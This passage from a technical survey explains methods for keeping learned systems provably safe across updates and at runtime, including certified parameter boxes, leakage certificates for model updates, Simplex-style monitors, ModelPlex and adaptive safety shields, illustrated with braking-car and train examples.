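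Without a bound on the rate of change, no duration is provable, because the evidence gathered so far can't rule out the assumption failing before any given date. A regulator can still set an expiry date, but that is a decision and not a calculation. Engineers can make an estimate, like the 45% above, if they assume that the future will resemble the past. They can also replace the date with a condition to monitor. "Safe until 2035" becomes "safe for as long as nobody can solve this problem", and the following distance becomes safe for as long as no car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s². Such a condition helps only if somebody can tell when it stops holding. That is possible with braking, but harder with an attacker, who has good reason to keep a solution secret.

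## Can the system itself keep learning without losing its guarantee?

A fleet whose software changes every eight weeks never drives far enough between changes to show how rarely it causes a death. Any system that keeps learning has the same problem if each update invalidates the old evidence. One solution is to prove the guarantee in advance for every model an update could produce. Another is to bound the difference between each new model and the old one.

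Both approaches are meant to deal with *catastrophic forgetting*. A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training on a new task changes parameters that the network also needs for an old task, so performance on the old task can collapse even though that task has not changed. A common remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the old task. This usually reduces forgetting, but training can still change those parameters if doing so improves performance on the new task enough to outweigh the penalty.

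### A region of safe parameters

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, replace the penalty with a hard limit by certifying a whole region of parameters instead of a single model. Let $\theta$ be the list of the model's current parameters and $P$ the distribution of the old task's data. Let $\phi(\theta, x, y)$ be 1 if the model gives the wrong answer to input $x$, whose correct answer is $y$, and 0 otherwise. A connected region $T$ that contains $\theta$ is a *locally invariant domain* if

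$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\,[\phi(\theta', x, y)] \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T.$$

Every model in the region $T$ therefore has an error rate of at most $\alpha$ on the old task. The operator can then update the model using any training method and any data. If the new parameters lie outside $T$, the operator moves them to the nearest point of $T$, and the guarantee still holds. The guarantee covers only the old task, since nobody knows in advance what the new one will be.

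A region that contains only the current model meets the definition but allows no learning, so the aim is to find the largest region. Finding it exactly is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use boxes, in which each parameter has its own interval of allowed values. To check a box, they calculate lower and upper bounds on each neuron's output, layer by layer, that hold for any parameters in the box. An example counts as correct only if the lower bound on the right label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score. This method, *interval bound propagation*, takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once. It can reject a safe box, but it never counts an example as correct if some model in the box gets it wrong.

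The search widens the intervals, then narrows them if the worst-case accuracy falls too low. It uses a smooth substitute for accuracy because a count of right answers has no slope to follow. The final certificate still uses the real count.

The data are only a sample of the old task, so the worst-case error measured on them must be below $\alpha$ by the same margin as in the pedestrian example. For 1,000 test examples and a 5% risk that they are misleading, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The test examples must not have been used to choose the box.

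### A worked example with two parameters

Suppose a model decides whether a car should brake. Its inputs are the closeness $x_1$ of the car in front and the speed $x_2$ at which the gap is closing, both suitably scaled. The car brakes if $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 \ge 1$.

The old task has two cases. In the urgent case, $x = (1, 2)$, the car must brake. In the mild case, $x = (1, 0.5)$, it must not, because needless braking could cause a crash behind it. The current parameters, $\theta = (0.4, 0.5)$, give scores of 1.4 and 0.65, so the model gets both cases right.

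Let $\theta_1$ move by up to $a$ and $\theta_2$ by up to $b$. The lowest score in the urgent case is $1.4 - a - 2b$, which must be at least 1. The highest score in the mild case is $0.65 + a + 0.5b$, which must stay below 1. The largest box centred on the current parameters has $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, so $\theta_1$ can range from 0.2 to 0.6 and $\theta_2$ from 0.4 to 0.6.

Training on a new task then gives $(0.5, 0.2)$. With these parameters, the urgent case would score 0.9 and the car would fail to brake. Projection moves each parameter that lies outside its interval to the nearest end of that interval. Here $\theta_1$ stays at 0.5 and $\theta_2$ rises to 0.4. The urgent case now scores 1.3, so the car brakes.

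Projection also blocks harmless updates. The parameters $(0.3, 0.9)$ would give scores of 2.1 and 0.75, which are right in both cases, but projection onto the box changes them to $(0.3, 0.6)$.

After the model has learned the second task, the operator computes a box for that task too and keeps only the overlap. If the second box allows $\theta_1$ from 0.45 to 0.7 and $\theta_2$ from 0.3 to 0.5, the overlap allows $\theta_1$ from 0.45 to 0.6 and $\theta_2$ from 0.4 to 0.5. Its area is less than a fifth of the first box's. The overlap can only shrink as tasks are added, so a model that keeps its old guarantees this way gradually loses room to learn.

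### What the constraint costs

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network on five tasks in turn, each covering two digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The method was competitive with elastic weight consolidation and other standard methods for reducing forgetting, and unlike them it guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

New learning suffered most when the model had to tell apart all the digits it had seen so far. In a test with two tasks, a model confined to the plain box labelled 20% of the new digits correctly. Freezing some parameters, so the search could give the others more room, raised this to 39% at best. When the researchers also used a little data from the second task to decide which parameters needed room, accuracy reached 73%, though it varied a lot between runs. An operator can supply this data for a planned update, such as support for another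 language, but not for an unexpected change in how other agents behave.

Keeping old data also helps because the operator can compute a new box around the current parameters instead of relying on the shrinking overlap. In the experiments, each new box used 200 stored examples from every old task. A strict guarantee from so few examples would need a margin of 8.7 percentage points.

The computation is affordable, at least for small networks. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds on average, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

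Depth is a more serious limit because the intervals grow looser with each layer, which leaves the early layers of a deep network almost no room to change. In tests with large language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept the models fixed and trained only one layer on top, for example to detect hate speech. The guarantees were useful and accuracy on new datasets fell only slightly, but the guarantees would not hold if the underlying language model changed.

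### Safe updates for a system that acts

A classifier's predictions don't change its test set, but in reinforcement learning a new policy visits different states from the old one. A certificate based on the old policy's experience may therefore not cover the states the new one visits. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids this problem by checking every dangerous state, whether or not any policy is likely to reach it.

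This requires a table of every state in which at least one action is unsafe, together with all the safe actions in that state. An action counts as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. Engineers can often generate the table from a rule, such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe", and don't need to know how likely each outcome is. But the system has no protection in a dangerous state that is missing from the table.

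The method then searches for a box of parameters in which every policy's most likely action is safe in every listed state. If $M$ actions are safe in a state and the policy gives them a total probability above $M/(M+1)$, the most likely of them has a probability above $1/(M+1)$. All the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the policy's most likely action is safe. With three safe actions out of four, the total must exceed 75%. Training on the new task proceeds as usual, except that the parameters are projected into the box after each step.

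The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, a starting policy that already passes the test, and a system that always takes its top choice. It also assumes that every listed state has a safe action, which makes the table hard to write, because some states that look safe are not. A car 5 m from a wall at 20 m/s has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Engineers would have to count that state as unsafe too, along with every earlier state from which the car cannot avoid reaching it. Finding these states amounts to the kind of reachability calculation used for the pursuit games.

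Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained ten policies on one map and then adapted each to a map where the holes were in different places.

| Method of adaptation | Safe choices in dangerous states, old map | Policies that stayed safe on old map | Policies that reached goal on old map | Policies that reached goal on new map |
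|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 88% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Without a constraint, the policies still picked a safe action in 88% of dangerous states, but nine of the ten led the agent into a hole. One unsafe action on the agent's route is enough to cause a fall, so a high average over states is poor evidence of safety.

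In the second game, Poisoned Apple, an agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. SafeAdapt again kept every choice safe, while the other two methods averaged 93% safe choices. None of the adapted policies took a poisoned apple on the old map, so the test runs did not reveal the risk that the certificate removed. SafeAdapt matched unconstrained training on the new map, with an average reward of 0.96. On the old map its reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, as it did without a constraint. The certificate does not preserve skill, since an agent that never collects anything would also satisfy it.

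On an 8 by 8 version of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the old map but reached the new goal in only 88% of runs, compared with 100% for the other methods. These environments are tiny compared with a street, which has far too many states to list.

### Certifying where an update changed behaviour

Boxes restrict training from the start, but a developer can instead train more freely and then check where the new model's decisions differ from the old one's. Some regulators already accept updates that developers declare in advance, but this makes sense only if an update changes what the developer said it would.

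*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) turns this into a certificate. Before training, the developer commits to a *change envelope*, a set of inputs on which decisions may change, such as medical questions. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of this set so that nobody can change it later. After training, the original and updated models answer a random sample of real inputs. The *leakage* is the share of inputs outside the envelope on which their decisions differ. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

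Leakage was high in ordinary updates. After Usama and Qadir trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, it changed 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects, and 7.7% of all its decisions on those subjects switched between right and wrong. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because average accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points. Numerical noise explains little of this, since running the unchanged model with its inputs grouped differently altered only 0.7% of decisions.

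Their remedy, *anchoring*, adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\right].$$

$p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the old and new models' probabilities for their next word or symbol, $\mathrm{KL}$ is a standard measure of how much they differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The questions $x$ need no labels but must have the same format as those the model will receive in use. Anchoring reduced the medical update's leakage to 3.3%, or 1.4% with a stronger penalty. Anchoring also cut leakage from 21.8% to 1.6% in an update that taught the model to file science and technology news under business, and the model learned the new rule just as well.

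The certificate remains valid even if the operator checks the results continuously and stops as soon as they look good enough. An ordinary statistical bound can fail under such checking. A simulation that recalculated one every five samples wrongly approved 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%. A bound that holds at every moment needs more data. If no decision changes in $t$ samples, the leakage is at most $\ln((t+1)/\delta)/t$, so certifying 2% with 95% confidence takes about 450 samples. The rule of three needs only 150, but the sample size must be fixed beforehand.

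Certificates for successive updates can be combined. If the first and last models disagree on an input outside every envelope, some pair of consecutive models must also disagree on it. The total drift outside all the envelopes is therefore at most the sum of the leaks. Usama and Qadir tested this with four successive updates, covering medicine, law, the news rule and a set of edited facts.

| Decisions changed outside all four envelopes | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
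|---|---|---|
| Measured after plain updates | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Measured after anchored updates | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Certified limit, anchored, first and last models compared directly | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Certified limit, anchored, four certificates added together | 12.0% | 17.6% |

Adding up the bounds from each update gives a much looser result than comparing the newest model directly with the original. The sum counts an input again each time its decision changes, and each certificate adds a statistical margin. At 5% per update, the sum would reach 100% after 20 updates. The direct comparison avoids this, but the operator has to keep the original running. Anyone who uses an audit to choose which model to deploy also needs fresh data or a stricter test for the next audit, because the next model depends on the old data.

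A low average can hide large changes in one area. One anchored update that edited facts in Qwen leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about nine in ten answers to questions closely related to the edits. The method also fails for open-ended conversation. Regrouping the inputs of an unchanged model altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its replies, so no update could be certified at 5% or 10%. For multiple-choice decisions, however, anchored updates received certificates on models with up to 72 billion parameters.

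### Certifying that the new model is no worse

Leakage includes improvements, so a developer may also want to know whether an update made the model worse overall. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents DISCERN, a method for checking this with few labels (correct answers supplied by people).

For one input, let $D$ be the new model's error minus the old model's, so $D$ is 1 if only the new model is wrong, $-1$ if only the old one is wrong and 0 otherwise. Let $A$ be 1 if the two models give different answers and 0 if they agree. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so $D = 0$. Hence

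$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[D] = \mathbb{E}[D A], \qquad |\Delta| \le P(A = 1),$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase in the error rate. Suppose the models disagree on 200 of 10,000 inputs. On those 10,000, the new model can be at most 2 percentage points worse, whatever the right answers are. If that isn't good enough, people need to label only the 200. If the new model is right on 90 of them, the old one on 80 and neither on 30, the new model is better by 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 points.

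DISCERN usually labels only a random share of the disagreements and weights those more heavily to compensate. The choice must not depend on the outcome. Reviewing a case because a customer complained, for example, would bias the result.

With a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. Audits of harmless updates with more disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every input. The 95% interval missed the true difference in one of 4,290 simulated audits without drift.

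Drift made the interval less reliable. It missed the running average of the difference in 6.4% of audits under smooth drift and 15.9% under sudden bursts, above the 5% it allows. Balachandran then restarted the calculation every 2,000 inputs. With restarts, the interval missed in 0.01% of these 2,000-input windows under smooth drift and 6.5% under bursts. Without restarts, it had missed in 6.3% and 15.6% of the same audits. The improvement under bursts is smaller than it looks, because the rates with restarts are per window and the rates without them are per audit. Each audit had 20 windows, so a 6.5% rate means an average of 1.3 windows with a miss per audit, though these may have been concentrated in a few audits.

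### Reusing parts of an old proof

Sometimes the new model needs a full new proof. *Incremental verification* saves work by reusing parts of the old model's proof. According to *Learning to Formulate* (2026), a paper on computer hardware design, a reused proof remains sound as long as nothing it depends on has changed. The verifier needs a complete record of which steps depend on which, with no circular dependencies, and must recheck every step that the change affects.

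In a neural network almost everything depends on the parameters, so even a small update affects most of the proof. A verifier often proves a property by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether particular neurons are active, and it can reuse those splits after an update. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a tool, IVAN, that keeps the tree of splits from the old network and uses it to guide the proof for an updated network of the same architecture. IVAN still recalculates the bounds in each case rather than assuming that the old conclusions hold.

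Other methods reuse results between different questions about one network, which helps when the specification changes but the network does not. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses contradictions found during earlier proofs. Another technique stores a *template*, a range of values at an intermediate layer from which the verifier has already proved the desired result. If a new question leads to values inside that range, the verifier can stop there. In a seven-layer network with a template after the second layer, a match in 60% of cases would save $0.6 \times 5/7$, or 43%, of the work, not counting the work of making and searching templates.

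The actual speedup can be much smaller. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that templates sometimes slow verification down. Their tool, which decides when to use templates, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous template method. Reuse can speed up frequent verification, but frequent verification is still necessary.

### When the old task itself changes

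All these methods control the effects of the system's own updates, measured against a fixed reference such as an old dataset, a table of unsafe actions or an old model. If other agents change what is dangerous, the reference is out of date.

In the braking example, suppose front cars begin to brake harder, so that the mild case now requires braking too. The highest score that any model in the certified region can give this case is $0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, which is below 1, so none of them brakes. They all still meet the old specification, and the projection would undo any update that made a model brake here. SafeAdapt has the same problem if somebody moves a hole without changing the table.

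Comparisons between models can also miss mistakes that the models share. If pedestrians learn a trick that causes the same mistake in the old and new models, DISCERN can correctly certify that the new one is no worse, and leakage would be zero. Anchoring could even preserve the mistake, because it trains the new model to repeat the old one's decisions.

People may also respond to the update, which makes the inputs differ from those in the audit. Usama and Qadir show that if no kind of input outside the envelope becomes more than $w$ times as common, the share of all inputs that leak grows by at most a factor of $w$. A leak of 2% could become 6% if some inputs became three times as common. Like the earlier bound on ratios, this bound assumes that no inputs appear that never occurred before.

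A better reference would already allow for other agents' learning. Engineers could mark an action as unsafe if any response within the other agents' physical limits could make it lead to harm, as in a pursuit game. A box built from such a table would cover both the system's updates and any new behaviour within those limits. It would also be smaller, since fewer actions would count as safe, and some states might have no safe action left. If the limits changed, the operator would have to compute a new box. Until somebody noticed the change, the projection would keep pulling the system back to behaviour that was no longer safe.

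## How can a system notice in time that its assumptions have failed?

An outdated guarantee does less harm if the system can detect the problem while running and switch to safer behaviour. The usual design for this is the *Simplex architecture*, which Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues described in the 1990s as a way to upgrade control software without stopping the machine.

### The Simplex architecture

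An unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A simpler fallback controller is proven to keep the system safe if it takes over in any of a certain set of states. A runtime monitor checks the state continually and switches to the fallback before the system can leave that set. The unverified controller can change every night without affecting the proof, which covers only the fallback and the rule for switching to it. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) traces shields back to this architecture.

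Simplex protects against a bad controller, but the fallback's proof has assumptions too. If it assumes that no car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s², neither the controller nor the fallback is guaranteed to avoid a collision when one does. The monitor therefore has to check the assumptions as well as the state, and when a failed assumption triggers the fallback, the fallback has to work without that assumption.

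### Enough time to act

The switch prevents harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{fallback}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the delay before the monitor raises an alarm, $t_{\text{fallback}}$ is the time the fallback needs to take full effect, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from when the assumption fails until the harm becomes unavoidable.

Suppose the front car in the following-distance example hits a stationary lorry and stops dead. The rear car is 43.2 m behind, travelling at 20 m/s. During its half-second response it covers 10.4 m and speeds up to 21.5 m/s, leaving 32.8 m. It would take 57.8 m to stop with ordinary braking at 4 m/s², but only 28.9 m with emergency braking at 8 m/s². If it starts with ordinary braking, it can still avoid the crash by switching to emergency braking within 0.875 s of the front car's stop. If the brakes take 0.3 s to reach full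 force, the monitor has 0.575 s to raise the alarm.

A monitor raises fewer false alarms if it waits for more evidence. Suppose a radar estimates the deceleration of the car ahead ten times a second, and 5% of readings in normal traffic wrongly exceed 8 m/s². Sounding an alarm at every such reading would cause about 1,800 false alarms an hour, so the monitor waits for several in a row.

| Readings in a row | Longest delay | Average driving time between false alarms | Gap needed |
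|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 s | 14 minutes | 40.3 m |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 4.7 hours | 41.4 m |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 94 hours | 42.4 m |
| 6 | 0.6 s | 1,900 hours | 43.4 m |
| 7 | 0.7 s | 37,000 hours | 44.4 m |

A car that keeps 43.2 m can wait for five readings but not six. With five readings, a fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would brake hard for no reason about 107 times a day. Each extra reading requires about another metre of road and makes false alarms 20 times rarer. The table assumes that errors are independent, but real ones often come in runs. A metal bridge might cause false radar readings for a whole second, and then seven readings are little better than three.

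Waiting also makes missed alarms more likely. If the radar misses a real stop in 5% of readings, the chance that the first five all register it is $0.95^5$, or 77%, so the alarm would come too late in nearly a quarter of these emergencies. Accepting any four of the last five readings raises the chance of a timely alarm to 98%, but causes a false alarm about every 75 minutes.

### Turning assumptions into checks

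Software components often come with an *assume-guarantee contract*, which states what the component may assume about its surroundings ($A$) and what it promises in return ($G$). Engineers can prove before deployment that $A$ implies $G$, but they can check $A$ itself only in use. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, add a monitor, which turns the contract into

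$$(A \Rightarrow G) \wedge (\neg A \Rightarrow \text{Alarm}).$$

One example is a program that adds up the distance travelled from a stream of GPS points. Each line of input gives the time, latitude and longitude of one point. The monitor checks, for instance, that times never go backwards and that latitudes lie between −90 and 90. Before deployment, a second proof shows that valid input never triggers an alarm.

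The monitor has access only to what the program reads, so the second half of the formula can fail. Sokolsky and colleagues compare two versions of the program. One reads number by number and ignores line breaks. If a new sensor adds altitude to each point, this version reads altitudes as times, and the monitor soon raises repeated alarms. The other version reads line by line and skips the altitude. But if the line breaks disappear, it reads only the first point and reports a wrong distance, and the monitor raises no alarm. A final field giving the number of points would expose the loss.

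For physical systems, a tool called ModelPlex, by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives monitors from the verified model itself and proves them correct. Take a train that must stop before point $e$ on the track. It is at position $x$ with speed $v$, and every $T$ seconds its controller chooses between accelerating at $A$ and braking at $B$. The model permits acceleration only if

$$x + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B} \le e,$$

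so that the train can accelerate for a full cycle and still stop in time. At 20 m/s, with $A$ = 0.5 m/s², $B$ = 1 m/s² and $T$ = 1 s, it needs 230 m of clear track. The *controller monitor* checks this condition before each command and vetoes acceleration if it fails.

The *model monitor* checks afterwards whether the train moved as the model allows. If the train brakes for a second and loses only 0.6 m/s instead of 1 m/s, the model has left something out, perhaps wet leaves on the rails. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends ModelPlex to imperfect measurements, explains that this alarm is harder to act on than one about a bad command. The system can discard a bad command before it reaches the brakes, but a violation of the model has already had a physical effect. At 0.6 m/s² the train needs 333 m to stop from 20 m/s, while the model predicts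 200 m. If only 250 m of track is left, the train can't stop in time even if the alarm is immediate.

### Combining uncertain monitors

Often a monitor can give only a probability that an assumption holds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combine several such probabilities into one. They verify the system under explicit assumptions, build a monitor for each assumption, and adjust each monitor's output until it matches how often the assumption holds. If safety requires two assumptions to hold at once, the simplest combination is the product of their probabilities, $M_1 M_2$.

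Averaging the probabilities that each assumption holds can hide a likely failure. If the motion model fits with probability 0.9 but the sensor works with probability only 0.1, the average is 0.5, while the product is 0.09. However, the product treats the assumptions as roughly independent, and they may not be, since ice can lengthen braking distances and disrupt a sensor at the same time.

Even good monitors together give a fairly weak guarantee. If each can be wrong by up to 0.05 and the product of their outputs is 0.9, the theorem guarantees only that both assumptions hold with probability $0.85^2$, or 72%.

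Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a bound for runs in which the assumptions have failed:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{assumptions fail}) \le e_1 + e_2.$$

Here $e_1$ is an upper bound on how often real runs that the model leaves out turn out safe, and $e_2$ is the same bound for modelled runs that break the assumptions. If both are 0.05, at most 10% of runs with failed assumptions end safely, so an alarm predicts trouble well. Cautious guarantees don't have this property. A car with slightly too small a gap is usually fine, so $e_2$ would be large and most alarms would not be followed by trouble.

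Another of their theorems is more useful for protection. If the combined figure exceeds the chance that the assumptions hold by at most $e$, it also exceeds the chance of safety by at most $e$, because runs that meet the verified assumptions are always safe.

Two simulated case studies tested monitors on a small car that had to get up a hill and an underwater vehicle that had to follow a pipeline. One measure of a monitor is how often it scores a case that ends safely above one that doesn't; guessing would achieve 50%. For the car, the two monitors achieved 70% and 67%, and the product of their scores achieved 78%. For the underwater vehicle, the figures were 80%, 66% and 82%. At worst, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both studies. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but barely changed it for the car.

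### Checking a certificate only where it matters next

Some monitors check the proof itself as the system moves. The discussion of invariant sets used a function $h$ to show that a system could not leave a safe set. Engineers often train a neural network to serve as such a function, here called $B$, but verifying the network over every state can take hours or fail. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor that verifies $B$ only over the states the system could reach soon.

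1. Every $\varepsilon$ seconds it reads the system's current state.
2. From known limits on the controls, it computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a set time. It doesn't need to know how the controller works.
3. If the region contains no unsafe state, the check is finished.
4. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and the unsafe one for a point on the certificate's boundary, where $B = 0$.
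5. It tests whether the certificate's conditions hold around that point. As long as the same neurons are active, the network is a linear function, so the test is a set of linear inequalities. The monitor then tests neighbouring pieces of the boundary that lie within reach.
6. If any test fails, it triggers the fallback.

The timing condition determines how far ahead the monitor must look. Let $h$ now be the time the fallback needs, such as the time to stop a vehicle. A check takes up to $\varepsilon$ seconds, and its result is then used for up to another $\varepsilon$ seconds, until the next result arrives. The monitor must therefore look $h + 2\varepsilon$ seconds ahead and finish each check in less than $\varepsilon$ seconds. With checks every 0.1 s and a fallback that needs 5 s, it must look 5.2 s ahead.

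Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another. Verifying a small network in advance took 50 seconds, and verifying one with 8 layers of 16 neurons had not finished after two hours. The monitor needed less than 16 ms per step on average, well within the 100 ms between steps. But the theorem requires every check to finish in time, and checks take longest near the boundary, where a late result is most dangerous.

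One 16-layer network had a certificate that was known to be faulty. The number of alarms in 323 simulated runs depended heavily on how far ahead the monitor looked.

| Time looked ahead | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 (2%) |
| 8 s | 31 (10%) |
| 12 s | 68 (21%) |
| 16 s | 124 (38%) |
| 20 s | 181 (56%) |

These alarms were correct in that the certificate did fail somewhere the satellite could reach, though the satellite might not have gone there. A fallback that needs 20 s would have interrupted more than half the runs, while one that needs 4 s would have interrupted hardly any, so a faster fallback reduces unnecessary interruptions as well as risk.

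The reachable region comes from a model of both satellites. If the target manoeuvred in ways the model excludes, the region could miss the states that matter.

### Shields that learn during operation

A *static* shield uses one model and one specification to decide which actions to block or replace. If the model must allow for everything the designers were unsure about, the shield will be very cautious.

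In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reduce this caution without a new proof. They prove safety once for a family of models, leaving unknown quantities as symbols, and the shield then uses measurements during operation to narrow the family.

Suppose a train can brake at 1 m/s² on level track, but a downhill slope may take away up to 0.3 m/s². At first the shield can count on only 0.7 m/s², so it allows 286 m to stop from 20 m/s. The train then measures the slope's effect 25 times, with a standard error of 0.1 m/s² per measurement, and the average is 0.05 m/s². Except with probability one in a million, the true effect is at most

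$$0.05 + 4.75 \times \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{25}} = 0.145 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The shield can now use a deceleration of 0.855 m/s² and allow 234 m for stopping. The formula for a safe stop has not changed, but it now has a better value for deceleration.

Each such inference uses part of a fixed *safety budget*, the total probability of error that the designers accept. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop changing and the guarantee continues to hold. The shield must select which measurements to combine without using their values, because otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones. For a similar reason, it cannot reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

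The case studies compare an agent trained with this adaptive shield, one trained with a non-adaptive shield and one trained without a shield. Scores measure task performance, and overhead is the share of training time taken up by the adaptive shield.

| Case study | Crashes in training, no shield | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, non-adaptive shield | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
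| Train carrying goods over a hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 14.3% |
| Train on unfamiliar, irregular tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 2.5% |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 3.8% |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 7.2% |

There were no crashes with either shield, during or after training. The adaptive shield also recovered most of the performance lost with the non-adaptive one. The robot could not learn its task with the non-adaptive shield, which never let it use what it found out about the bridge. Of the 32 statements that had to be proved, 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

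The aircraft study comes closest to the problem of adapting agents. The intruder either follows a standard collision-avoidance system's instructions or may do anything. The shield starts by assuming the worst and permits gentler manoeuvres once it has evidence that the intruder complies. But the theorem assumes that the unknown quantities stay fixed during a run, and the bounds can only get tighter. The guarantee would no longer hold if a pilot complied for a while and then stopped. The method in *Deception Game* handles this better because it can raise the probability of a type of behaviour again after lowering it.

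### Shields for new requirements

Sometimes the safety requirements change while the model stays the same. For example, a robot exploring a building learns where it must not go only as it finds obstacles. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that computes one shield in advance for each possible requirement and combines the relevant ones during operation. For 20 requirements, this takes 20 shields, whereas preparing one for every combination would take about a million.

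To combine shields, the algorithm keeps only the actions that all of them permit. This can leave dead ends, where no action remains because, for example, one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. The algorithm marks each dead end as unsafe, along with any state from which the robot cannot be sure of avoiding it, and repeats this until no dead ends are left. The preparation took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield.

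A few seconds is a long time under the timing condition, and the robot might be somewhere the new shield does not cover. Corsi and colleagues solve both problems by treating everything the robot has not yet observed as unsafe. The current shield then keeps the robot inside the area it has already seen until a new shield covers its position. This works because the obstacles don't move. A person, however, could walk into the area while the robot was relying on it being clear.

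### Repairing the specification

Adaptive and dynamic shields can handle only the possibilities their designers listed. Georgescu and colleagues deal with a violated assumption by rewriting the specification.

In one example, a controller must run a mine's pump when the water is high and switch it off when there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield's behaviour is undefined. The repair then has three steps.

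1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened. Here it drops the assumption that the two dangers never coincide.
2. A second program checks whether any controller can still keep all the promises. Here none can.
3. The learning program weakens the promises just enough to make them possible. The pump now has to run in high water only if there is no methane.

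The new shield follows from the repaired specification, and engineers can read what changed. In simulation, a static shield that enforced both rules met the target in every training run but in no run after the assumption failed, while the repairing shield met it in all runs. However, the target was the repaired specification, which lets the mine flood for as long as methane is present. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and in other systems it may be less obvious which of two rules to keep.

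The second test used the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers. When the submarine began to use oxygen twice as fast as assumed, the repair kept the guarantee that the oxygen would never run out but, for some depths, removed the guarantee of reaching divers. The shield again prevented every failure, whereas a static shield based on the old oxygen rate failed every time.

Normal operation pauses during a repair, and Georgescu and colleagues warn that repairs can be slow for large specifications. A pause is acceptable in a game, and perhaps in a mine pump, but a car moving at 20 m/s needs a fallback whose safety doesn't depend on the failed assumption until the new shield is ready.

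### Conditions nobody can observe

A monitor can measure how hard the car in front is braking, but not how hard it could brake. A car with exceptional brakes therefore looks like any other until it uses them in an emergency. Cars in a fleet can share such observations, so one car can warn the others after a near miss, but it gets no advance warning itself.

Other assumptions don't fail at any particular moment. In an extended version of the mine example, the pump can always clear the water eventually only if the methane keeps disappearing for long enough to pump. However long the methane has lasted, it may still disappear tomorrow, so no finite record can show that the assumption is false. Georgescu and colleagues suggest a warning after an unusually long wait. This in effect replaces "eventually" with a deadline, which engineers could have put in the specification from the start.

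### Slow change below the threshold

Suppose a car's predictions of pedestrians are expected to miss in 10% of crossings, and its operator reviews 100 crossings a day. An alarm set to go off at 20 or more misses a day would give a false alarm about once in 500 days. If pedestrians change their habits and the true rate rises to 13%, a typical day has only 13 misses, so the alarm takes about a month on average to go off.

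Small excesses become visible sooner if the operator adds them up. The *CUSUM* method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + n_t - 11.5).$$

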